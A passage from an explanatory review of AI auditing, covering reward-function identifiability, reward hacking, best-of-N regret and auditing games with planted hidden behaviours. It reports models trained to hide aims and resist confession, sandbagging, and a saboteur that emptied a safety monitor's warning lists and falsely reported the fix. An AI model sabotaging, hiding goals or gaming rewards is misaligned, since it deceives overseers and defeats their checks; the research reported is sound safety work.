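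Kleppmann was right that the specification would become the bottleneck, though a better specification can make the proof take a lot of work again. His comparison with writing proofs by hand also matters less once AI writes them, because most of the remaining human effort then goes into the specification. Some specifications may also be too large for people to check. Lim and colleagues left out two of the most important libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and nobody could properly review a harness that covered them.

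### When a specification is easier to audit than behaviour

A short, precise rule is usually easier to audit than the behaviour it governs. "Return the last value saved under each key" takes a few seconds to read, and it covers more cases than anyone could test. The advantage shrinks as the specification grows. A reviewer of the SPARK library whose contracts were twice as long as its code might do just as well reading the code.

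An audit of a specification also stays valid longer than tests of a program. Testers have to start again after each change to the program, but if developers rewrite it and prove that the new version meets the same specification, the earlier audit still holds, provided that people's needs and the program's surroundings haven't changed.

Auditors can also test a specification before any program exists. The agents in Philipp's second project wrote a formal definition of the answers that a certain kind of solver should give. They calculated the answers to 615 small problems directly from the definition, and all of them matched an existing solver's. Another definition failed four of its six reviews, even though the project's own tool reported complete success every time. The reviewers had constructed specific cases in which the definition allowed a false conclusion. Philipp credits such counterexamples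 with revealing much of what the agents' own tests had missed, but he cautions that nearly all the reviewers used the same AI model and could share its mistakes.

Behaviour is easier to audit than to specify when nobody can write the rule down. Philipp's messaging program, for instance, had to look acceptable and run smoothly, which no contract expressed. Omissions are also easier to notice in use, because a reader can overlook a missing requirement, but someone has to explain why a connection fails at the first encrypted packet.

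Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about programs that break unwritten rules for how they should work. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for, so people can't notice them without knowing the rule. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

When software has been proved to meet its specification, auditing the specification also tells people how the program will behave, as long as the rest of the trusted base is sound. There is no comparable guarantee that a chat model follows its written guidelines, so a reviewer can find a bad rule by reading them but has to examine the model to learn whether it follows the good ones. The reward model is a kind of specification because it scores every answer, but nobody can read it line by line, so auditors mostly have to sample its scores,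 much as they would sample behaviour.

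## What theory says an audit of a reward function can establish

Some auditors sample a reward model's scores to judge whether developers can safely train a policy on them. Others have only the trained system and try to infer its objective from its behaviour. Researchers have worked out what each kind of evidence can show, mostly for simplified environments with a finite number of situations and actions.

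### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from the behaviour of someone who seems to be following it. A basic difficulty is that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so it fits any behaviour.

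*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a more worrying example. An agent can go to A, B or C, and its user likes A best, then B, then C. Suppose the agent has learned a reward that ranks them A, C, B. It still goes to A, so an auditor watching it sees nothing wrong. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

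Some differences between reward functions never matter. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Shaping adds reward when the agent moves to a higher-rated state and subtracts the same amount when it moves back. Discounting aside, a path that ends where it began earns nothing extra, so shaping gives the agent no reason to go in circles. Van Roy's faulty reward instead gave the agent 5 for every step it spent in the intermediate state. A shaping reward would have added reward on arrival and subtracted it on departure, so staying would have earned nothing. Any other kind of addition to a reward function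 changes the best policy for some combination of original reward and environment.

Other differences are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a robot can cross a rickety bridge. Reaching the far side is worth 10 and falling is worth −10, and each happens half the time, so crossing is worth 0 on average. A reward function with the signs reversed also makes crossing worth 0. The robot would behave identically under both, so observing it could not show which one it had. If engineers then repair the bridge so that the robot gets across nine times in ten, crossing is worth 8 under the original reward and −8 under the reversed one. More generally, a reward of x for arriving and −x for falling averages 0 on the old bridge and 0.8x on the repaired one, so choosing x can give the repaired crossing any value.

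Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Wherever the probabilities of outcomes differ between training and deployment, behaviour in training leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained in deployment. The result assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, not just the action itself.

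People's comparisons are more informative. Anyone who compared a clip of the robot arriving with one of it falling would settle the matter. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour would determine the reward for everything that can happen, provided that people choose according to the formula behind most reward models. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, because their choices would show only which clip is better, not by how much. When people prefer one clip 73 per cent of the time, the formula implies that its reward is one point higher. But real people don't follow the formula exactly, and nobody has unlimited comparisons.

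The ambiguity is often harmless. For most of the kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues examine, any reward function that fits the data perfectly gives an optimal policy, as long as the environment doesn't change. An auditor who can only watch behaviour can reduce the ambiguity by changing the environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can resolve it if the agent chooses with a known degree of randomness. In the first example, blocking the way to A would have been enough to expose the error.

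### Why a low average error is not enough

Auditors who have the reward model can test its scores directly, for example by measuring its average error on answers that people have judged. However, developers care about regret, the true value they lose by using the chosen policy instead of the best one, and regret can be large even when the average error is small.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers to a question. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The last answer has a true value of 0, but the model scores it 2. The mean error is 2/1,000, or 0.002, and the model orders about 99.8 per cent of pairs of answers correctly. Yet a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer gets a true value of 0, when the best answer would have got 1. An auditor who checked 100 of the answers at random would have a 90 per cent chance of missing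 the problem.

Real policies search only some of the possible answers. A common method, best-of-N sampling, draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. If one answer in 1,000 is mis-scored in this way, the chance of drawing at least one such answer is 1 − 0.999^N. The table shows the effect of increasing N, assuming the other answers' values are still spread evenly from 0 to 1.

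| Answers drawn (N) | Chance of drawing a mis-scored answer | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |

Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of draws improves the result at first. Beyond about 30 draws, the true value falls while the score keeps rising, and with 1,000 draws the chosen answer is worse than a single answer taken at random. The reward model and its average error stay the same throughout. Auditors therefore can't say whether a reward model is good enough without knowing how hard developers will optimise against it.

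*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that similar harm can occur in general. It comes from answers that the language model rarely produces but that eventually appear among the samples when N is large. In the worst case, regret shrinks only as the two-thirds power of the average error, so cutting that error to a thousandth may cut regret only to a hundredth. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper limit on regret that grows with the reward model's largest error instead of its average. In the example, the largest error is 2, which is more than the whole range of true values, so the limit gives no useful guarantee.

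A better method of learning from the data would not remove the problem. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, every learning method suffers regret that depends on how closely the available reward functions can approximate the true one and on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the answers a good policy would give.

These are worst cases, and a real reward model's errors may be harder for the optimiser to exploit, but optimisation tends to find them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a test set can show how accurate a reward function is only on the kind of data the set contains, and optimising the reward necessarily changes the kind of data the reward function is applied to.

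### A proxy that nobody could hack

Developers might hope for a reward function that is imperfect but still safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, state exactly what this would take. They call the imperfect reward a proxy. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

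J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no change that raises the proxy can lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, because no change that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring small differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning two rooms worth 2.5 in total above cleaning one worth 3.

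This assumes that the robot definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't. If it can also act at random, even the proxy that omits only the kitchen fails. That proxy gives 0 both to a robot that does nothing and to one that cleans only the kitchen. If the idle robot instead has a 1 per cent chance of cleaning the attic, it scores 0.01 on the proxy and beats the robot that cleans the kitchen, though its true value is 0.01 and the other robot's is 1. In the same way, whenever a proxy gives two behaviours the same score but their true values differ, a small random change can make it rank the worse one higher.

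Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are allowed, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that rate all policies equally, which are useless for training. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help. Useful unhackable proxies always exist when the set of policies is finite. But a language model samples its words from probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts, so it is probably closer to the case where all random policies are allowed.

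Skalse and colleagues call the condition arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the fault appears only in policies that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward may undervalue a policy that solves climate change, but nobody expects the robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings. They advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

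*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. It starts with a base policy, such as the language model before optimisation, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Reward hacking means getting less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. In the best-of-N example, the correlation between score and true value is 0.98 for answers drawn at random. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers is reward hacking under this definition, but choosing the best of 100 is not, since the true value of 0.90 is still well above the starting 0.50.

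Developers usually limit optimisation with a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes training as maximising the average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved. The best policy under this rule multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With the same mis-scored answers, a β of 0.5 makes the policy give a worthless answer 1.7 per cent of the time, and its average true value is 0.65. The share of worthless answers rises to 43 per cent at a β of 0.2 and to over 99 per cent at 0.1. A strong penalty is therefore safer but gives up some of the possible improvement. To choose the penalty well, developers need to know how wrong the scores can get, which is what they wanted to learn from the audit.

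### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Subtracting one reward function's scores from another's is a poor way to measure how different they are. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces an enormous difference without changing the best policy. If the rewards are all close to zero, reversing their signs produces a negligible difference, even though it reverses every preference.

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC to avoid such mistakes. It first adjusts both reward functions so that any two that differ only by potential shaping come out the same. It then calculates the correlation, ρ, between their rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, and turns this into a distance:

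distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards have distance 0 and opposite ones have distance 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising the wrong reward is at most a multiple of this distance. The multiple includes a factor K, the largest ratio of how often an optimised policy makes a transition to how often that transition appears in the chosen collection. With the 1,000 answers from before, ρ is about 0.98 and the distance is 0.11. But an optimised policy gives the worthless answer every time, while the collection contains it once in 1,000, so K is 1,000. The bound on regret is therefore about 1,000, although regret in this example cannot exceed 1.

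The distances in *STARC* use the actual odds of each outcome in the environment to allow for reward moving between the outcomes of one action without changing its average, as it did on the bridge. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret in the worst case, and that EPIC lacks this property. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. The distances are harder to interpret in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped version of itself was about 0.9, when it should have been 0, although the estimates still ranked several alternatives as expected.

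To use any of these distances, an auditor must compare the learned reward function with the true one. Researchers have the true reward function in benchmarks, but developers train a reward model because they can't write the true reward down. If they could, they could train on it instead.

There are two partial ways around this. Developers could build one unusually careful reference reward and compare less carefully built reward models with it. The EPIC distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances from a third, so if the reference is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new model is within 0.1 of the reference, the model is within 0.15 of the true reward. But someone has to show that the reference is that close, and building it is itself a way of specifying the objective better. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping reward models trained by different methods,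 since a large group that agrees is more likely to be right. However, the models' errors may not be independent, just as the errors of Knight and Leveson's student programmers were not.

### Looking inside learned rewards

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell tried inspecting learned reward functions directly. They thought a reward function might be easier to understand than a policy trained on it, just as a visitor being driven to the airport may be unable to predict the turns but knows where the car will end up.

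Michaud and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the reward in simple games, then made saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In one game, an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block in either of two corners. The network received images from before and after each move. The agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so only the first image shows where the goal was. But the map showed that the network's output depended almost entirely on the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to give 1 whenever no goal was visible, and tested this with made-up images. With the goal removed, the network gave about 1 when it should have given 0. With two goals, it gave about 0 instead of 1 to an agent that had just reached one of them.

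Michaud and colleagues found a real flaw in the reward network, then trained agents in a version of the game with two goals. The agents did almost as well with the flawed reward as with the true one. The network's reward was too low, but it was still higher for covering a goal than for leaving both in view. They note that the flaw would be disastrous if the game contained an object that erased all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

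In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display. Hiding the display made the reward much noisier, but an agent trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. With the display visible, the two agents earned 712 and 1,746 points, respectively. The maps correctly showed what the network relied on, but not how much worse the policy would perform without it. Michaud and colleagues warn that such methods can expose problems but are not guaranteed to, and may give engineers a false sense of security.

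Recent audits have also found many flaws in reward models for language models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that they still gave higher scores for length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier work on these problems. The models also gave higher scores to the styles of particular language models. A small correction inside the reward model could reduce some of the simpler biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model to identify six ways a policy might exploit it, including padding and prestigious-sounding language. Retraining against these weaknesses improved three reward models on benchmarks for bias.

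### What a shrinking uncertainty means

*The Alignment Auditor* infers a range of possible reward functions instead of a single one. Its main experiment compares a language model's replies before and after the model was trained to be less toxic. The researchers assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and that the trained model's reply to a prompt usually earns a higher reward than the original model's. They start with a wide range of possible weights and narrow it over five rounds of data.

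For a version of Meta's Llama model with about a billion parameters, a measure of the spread of possible weights (the logarithm of its squared volume) was −196 after single-round inference and −897 after the five-round procedure. The researchers call this a dramatic reduction in ambiguity, but it is the total across many weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers that this model uses to represent a piece of text, the range for a typical weight narrowed by only about 16 per cent. Accuracy at telling which reply came from the trained model fell from 76.0 to 75.2 per cent.

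Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether the data come in one batch or five, so the narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximation used, not from the division into rounds.

Even if the range of weights really did narrow, that would show only that the data had ruled out other weights on the assumed features. Suppose someone fits a straight line to points on the curve y = x² between 0 and 1. With enough points, the slope settles precisely at 1, but at x = 2 the line predicts 1.83 when the right answer is 4. In the same way, the range of weights can shrink around a wrong answer if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of those features. The researchers acknowledge that assuming a weighted sum is restrictive for complex behaviour.

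They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about a text's reward and how unusual the text is, which they take as evidence that uncertainty is high when the method can't be trusted. But the reward is a weighted sum, so uncertainty about the weights has a larger effect as the features move away from their typical values, and much of this correlation follows from the arithmetic. In a better test, they added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and checked whether the uncertainty could be used to identify the resulting replies. It was much better for this than an ordinary toxicity classifier, which was barely better than chance.

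The most persuasive evidence came from training new policies on the inferred rewards. A policy trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxicity by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Policies trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a policy trained on the true reward. The researchers could make this comparison because they had chosen the true reward, a toxicity classifier, but an auditor of a released model would have no known true reward to compare against.

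### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

An audit can use a single example to prove that a reward function is flawed. If everyone agrees that a short, correct answer is better than a long, wrong one, and the reward model scores the wrong one higher, then the reward model is flawed. Showing this doesn't require a complete statement of what makes an answer good. However, the example doesn't establish whether the flaw would do any harm, as the game with two goals showed.

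Proving that no harmful flaw exists would take much more. The auditor would need a way to judge the true value of any answer, knowledge of how conditions in use will differ from those in training, and an upper limit on the reward model's error across every answer an optimised policy might produce. Sampling can't supply that limit. If 3,000 sampled answers are all scored correctly, the rule for failure-free tests lets the auditor be 95 per cent confident only that at most about one in 1,000 is mis-scored, the rate assumed in the table. Checking every answer is impossible, because a model that chooses among 50,000 word fragments can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 fragments each.

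Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* adds that this kind of theory doesn't help when a policy learns the wrong goal from a sound reward function, which may be the bigger problem.

Auditors can still search more efficiently than by sampling at random. In the best-of-N example, an auditor who reads one random answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a mis-scored one. If she draws 1,000 answers and reads only the highest-scoring one, her chance is 63 per cent. This works because she selects answers by score, as the optimiser does, though she may miss flaws that only a stronger optimiser would reach.

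Training a policy and studying how it earns its reward goes further, but it doesn't find every flaw either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, retraining the reward model against known exploits left its test-set accuracy about the same, and the next policy hacked it mostly through exploits that had not appeared in the first round.

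## Experiments in which auditors search for planted behaviour

An audit that finds three unwanted behaviours in a model may have found all of them or only a small fraction. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many there were. Basili and Selby knew every fault in the programs their participants tested, but nobody has such a list for a trained language model. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one team plants an unwanted behaviour in a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

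Software testers had a similar idea in the 1970s. Suppose a manager secretly adds 20 bugs to a program, and the testers find 15 of them along with 30 bugs that were already there. The testers have found three-quarters of the planted bugs. If the original bugs are equally hard to find, they have found about three-quarters of those too, so there were about 40 originally and about 10 remain.

In a 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to hide this aim. Three of four human teams discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent, and the teams couldn't play again because they knew the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes the same problem. Its one team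 of auditors examined ten models for signs of deliberately poor performance on tests, and the paper acknowledges that such a game can't measure a detection rate.

### Agents in place of human teams

In July 2025, a group at Anthropic that included some of the same researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start the same game from scratch as often as needed. One agent investigated the model from Marks and colleagues' game. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that show which concepts are active inside it. In one run, the agent used these tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then checked and confirmed that it did.

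The agent uncovered the hidden aim in only 13 per cent of single runs, partly because it tended to fix on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. That is a modest gain, because if runs succeeded independently, just four would have a 43 per cent chance of including at least one success. Either the runs tended to fail for the same reasons, or the pooling step often lost a right answer among the wrong ones. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

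Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model it examined and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agent struggled with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion, and with ones that are hard to provoke, such as writing code that works only for the supplied tests. The researchers had planted the behaviours through written instructions, not training. People also had to read the many suspicious conversations the agent produced. With only ten behaviours, the true detection rate could be from about 35 to 93 per cent.

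The last of the three agents had an easier job, which was to write a test for a behaviour that researchers described to it. Its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison with the 42 per cent, but the gap suggests that auditors do much better when told what to look for. A specification that names unwanted behaviours gives them that information.

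### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They made a saboteur from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal code. They instructed this model to sabotage Anthropic's work, collected its answers, and trained a copy on those answers with the instruction removed.

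They made three saboteurs this way. The instruction for one was to do as much damage as possible, and for the other two it was to be subtle. They also trained one of the subtle two on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic because of the company's misconduct. None of the three learned to hide from auditors. When a user asked one of them to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, it replaced the monitor's lists of warning signs with empty ones and reported the problem fixed.

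Petri, an automated auditor, expanded about 700 short instructions into roughly 2,100 conversations, scored each one and wrote a report on each model. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the paper and does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model.

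On their own, Petri's reports exposed only the most destructive saboteur. For the other two, the scores and summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall reports left it out and the average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. A few serious incidents barely change an average over thousands of conversations, just as one badly mis-scored answer barely changes a reward model's average error. Bowman caught these two models by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

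The comparison was also unusually hard for Petri because the benign models in the game misbehaved more than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic released. Petri's average scores would have distinguished all three saboteurs from the released model.

Catching three saboteurs out of three doesn't show that the audit nearly always works, because an audit that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch three in a row 1 time in 20. Similarly, an audit that wrongly flags 78 per cent of benign models would still clear two out of two about 1 time in 20. These saboteurs were also easier to catch because they sometimes attacked coding projects unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Petri more chances to observe sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, because no single conversation would show that the sabotage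 was deliberate. Auditors would have to measure whether the model did worse on certain tasks than it should, and the team has not seen its automated auditors do this well.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues made enough models to measure detection rates properly. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, using a different combination of training methods for each copy, and trained all 56 models not to confess. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

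The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools and did 16 runs for each combination of audited model and tool set, for a total of more than 11,000 runs. The table shows some of the results.

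| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Conversations collected by Petri | 30.9% |
| A copy of the model adjusted internally to be more honest | 22.3% |
| Replies whose opening words a helper model had chosen | 51.6% |
| User messages written by the audited model, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Passages that the audited model continued as plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |

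The last three tools all take the audited model out of its usual role as an assistant answering a question, where it has learned to hide its planted behaviour. One such behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. An agent limited to ordinary chat rarely found this, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues report that when the audited model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced lines such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety". The agent then made the same claim and received the praise. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

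Most of the improvement came from the helper model. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it.

Some tools made the agent worse at identifying planted behaviour. The copy of the model adjusted to be more honest often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Petri's conversations mostly concerned sabotage, and agents that read the summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions of their own as agents that didn't. Petri still helped with some behaviours. Agents with its conversations identified the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

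Agents also misread good evidence. One planted behaviour was growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described exactly this, but agents attributed it to a wish to please the user. Basili and Selby's testers had likewise missed faults that were visible on their screens.

How Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour affected auditing success at least as much as the choice of tools. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training not to confess it. Success on these models averaged 51.3 per cent across all the tools and reached 86.6 per cent with plain-text continuation and a helper. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training. Success on these averaged 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.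 Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which models are most like the ones auditors will face.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, checked whether planted software faults are as hard to find as real ones. They used one European Space Agency program with 38 real faults and seven smaller programs with about 130 faults that engineers had planted by hand. No program had both kinds of fault, so to give the programs a common basis for comparison, they had a tool make thousands of small changes to all eight, such as swapping one arithmetic operation for another or deleting a statement. They then measured how often random sets of 100 tests detected each change and each fault.

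The tests detected real faults about as often as they detected the automatic changes, but they detected hand-planted faults less often. A detection rate measured on hand-planted faults would therefore have underestimated the rate for real faults, perhaps because people who plant a fault try not to make it obvious. However, the evidence on real faults comes from a single program.

With language models, researchers more often worry that planted flaws are too easy to find. Experimenters usually plant a flaw by training the model briefly on one subject, which can leave obvious traces inside it, while natural flaws presumably develop during long and varied training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters.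 They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

They then tried to identify the habits with four techniques for inspecting a model's internals. Success still varied widely with the training method. The most realistic method mixed the habit into the preference training that the original model had received from its developers, and it usually produced some of the models whose habits were hardest to identify. Habits learned by imitating another model were also hard to identify. One technique, which uses a language model to describe another model's internal activity, identified the habit 16 per cent of the time in the imitators and 41 per cent in the models trained directly. These models had only about a billion parameters, and the study tested internal inspection, whereas AuditBench's most successful tools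 use only a model's inputs and outputs. The results still give some reason to think that published detection rates are too high.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found an effect in the opposite direction, which arises when planting a behaviour damages a model's other abilities. The models in one published set performed 86 per cent as well as the original on a test of chat quality, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original's. In another set of 19 models, one technique for reading internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Clumsy planting may therefore make flaws harder for that technique to find, which would make detection rates too low. Nobody has shown which effect is larger in models like AuditBench's.

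Sometimes the planting may fail. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 models from a smaller version of AuditBench based on Alibaba's Qwen, and only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour by a standard the team had set in advance. An auditor who finds nothing in the other six hasn't necessarily missed anything. This is less of a concern for the main set, where Sheshadri and colleagues report that all 56 models showed their planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

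Kane and colleagues also studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They train a small fraction of a model's adjustable numbers on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, because they expect a model with a hidden tendency to need less training to show it openly. They applied this method to a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't, a behaviour other researchers had discovered only through a large automated search for prompts. Training 5 per cent of the adjustable numbers produced 64 per cent as much of the behaviour as training all of them. The same amount of training produced no angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs, two behaviours that the earlier search had failed to find in the model.

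With this method, auditors don't have to guess when a behaviour appears, but they still have to guess what it is. Natural flaws like this one are more realistic test cases than planted ones, but researchers can use only the flaws already found, and those are probably easier to find than the rest.

AuditBench's scoring is also lenient, because an agent that always submitted the same ten common suspicions, starting with flattery and deference, would sometimes succeed without investigating. A developer who received ten guesses would still have to work out which, if any, was right.

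But auditors have improved since Haiku 4.5. In September 2026, *How good are slop-vestigators* tested 12 newer models on a different task, investigating the logs of a real incident involving AI agents. The best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5 per cent when judged against a human investigation, and more capable models generally did better. Newer models would probably beat 58 per cent on AuditBench, but the models that developers need to audit have also become more capable.

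### What a clean audit is worth

A detection rate is useful for working out how much a clean audit should reassure anyone. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw. Their audit finds such flaws 58 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models in this position, 100 have a flaw and the audit catches 58 of them. The remaining 942 pass, including 42 with a flaw, so a model that passes still has a 4.5 per cent chance of having one. For a detection rate d, the general formula is

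chance of a flaw after a clean audit = 0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

| Detection rate | Source of the rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | Hidden-aim game, single runs | 8.8% |
| 22% | AuditBench, hardest models, average of all tools | 8.0% |
| 42% | Hidden-aim game, pooled runs | 6.1% |
| 58% | AuditBench, all models, best tool | 4.5% |
| 87% | AuditBench, easiest models, best tool | 1.4% |

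Even with the best detection rate in the table, the chance of a flaw after a clean audit is more than one in a hundred. To reduce it from 10 per cent to one in a thousand with a single audit, developers would need a detection rate of 99.1 per cent. The result also depends heavily on the starting chance. If developers began with a 50 per cent chance of a flaw, a clean audit using the tool with a 58 per cent detection rate would still leave a 30 per cent chance. Better specification or training could lower the starting chance, which auditing couldn't do.

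Repeating the audit helps if each attempt has an independent chance of success. Three independent audits that each detect a flaw 58 per cent of the time would all miss it 7.4 per cent of the time, and a model that passed all three would have a 0.8 per cent chance of being flawed. If the audits share the same blind spots, as programs written separately from one specification often did, the second and third add nothing and the chance of a flaw stays at 4.5 per cent.

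AuditBench's results fall in between. With ordinary chat, the agent identified concern for animals in 94 per cent of runs and deference to mistaken users in 27 per cent, an average of about 60 per cent. Three independent audits that each caught 60 per cent of flaws would together miss about 6 per cent. But if half of all flaws were like concern for animals and half like deference, three audits would miss 20 per cent, nearly all of them like deference. The chance of a flaw after three clean audits would then be about 2.2 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent. Using a different tool for each audit should help, as Petri helped with deference, provided that the tools find different flaws.

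Auditors sometimes raise false alarms. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, showed an auditor model a few answers from a language model and asked the auditor to describe any hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. When the language model had no planted behaviour, the auditor correctly concluded that there was none in only 8 to 53 per cent of trials, depending on the instructions the language model had received.

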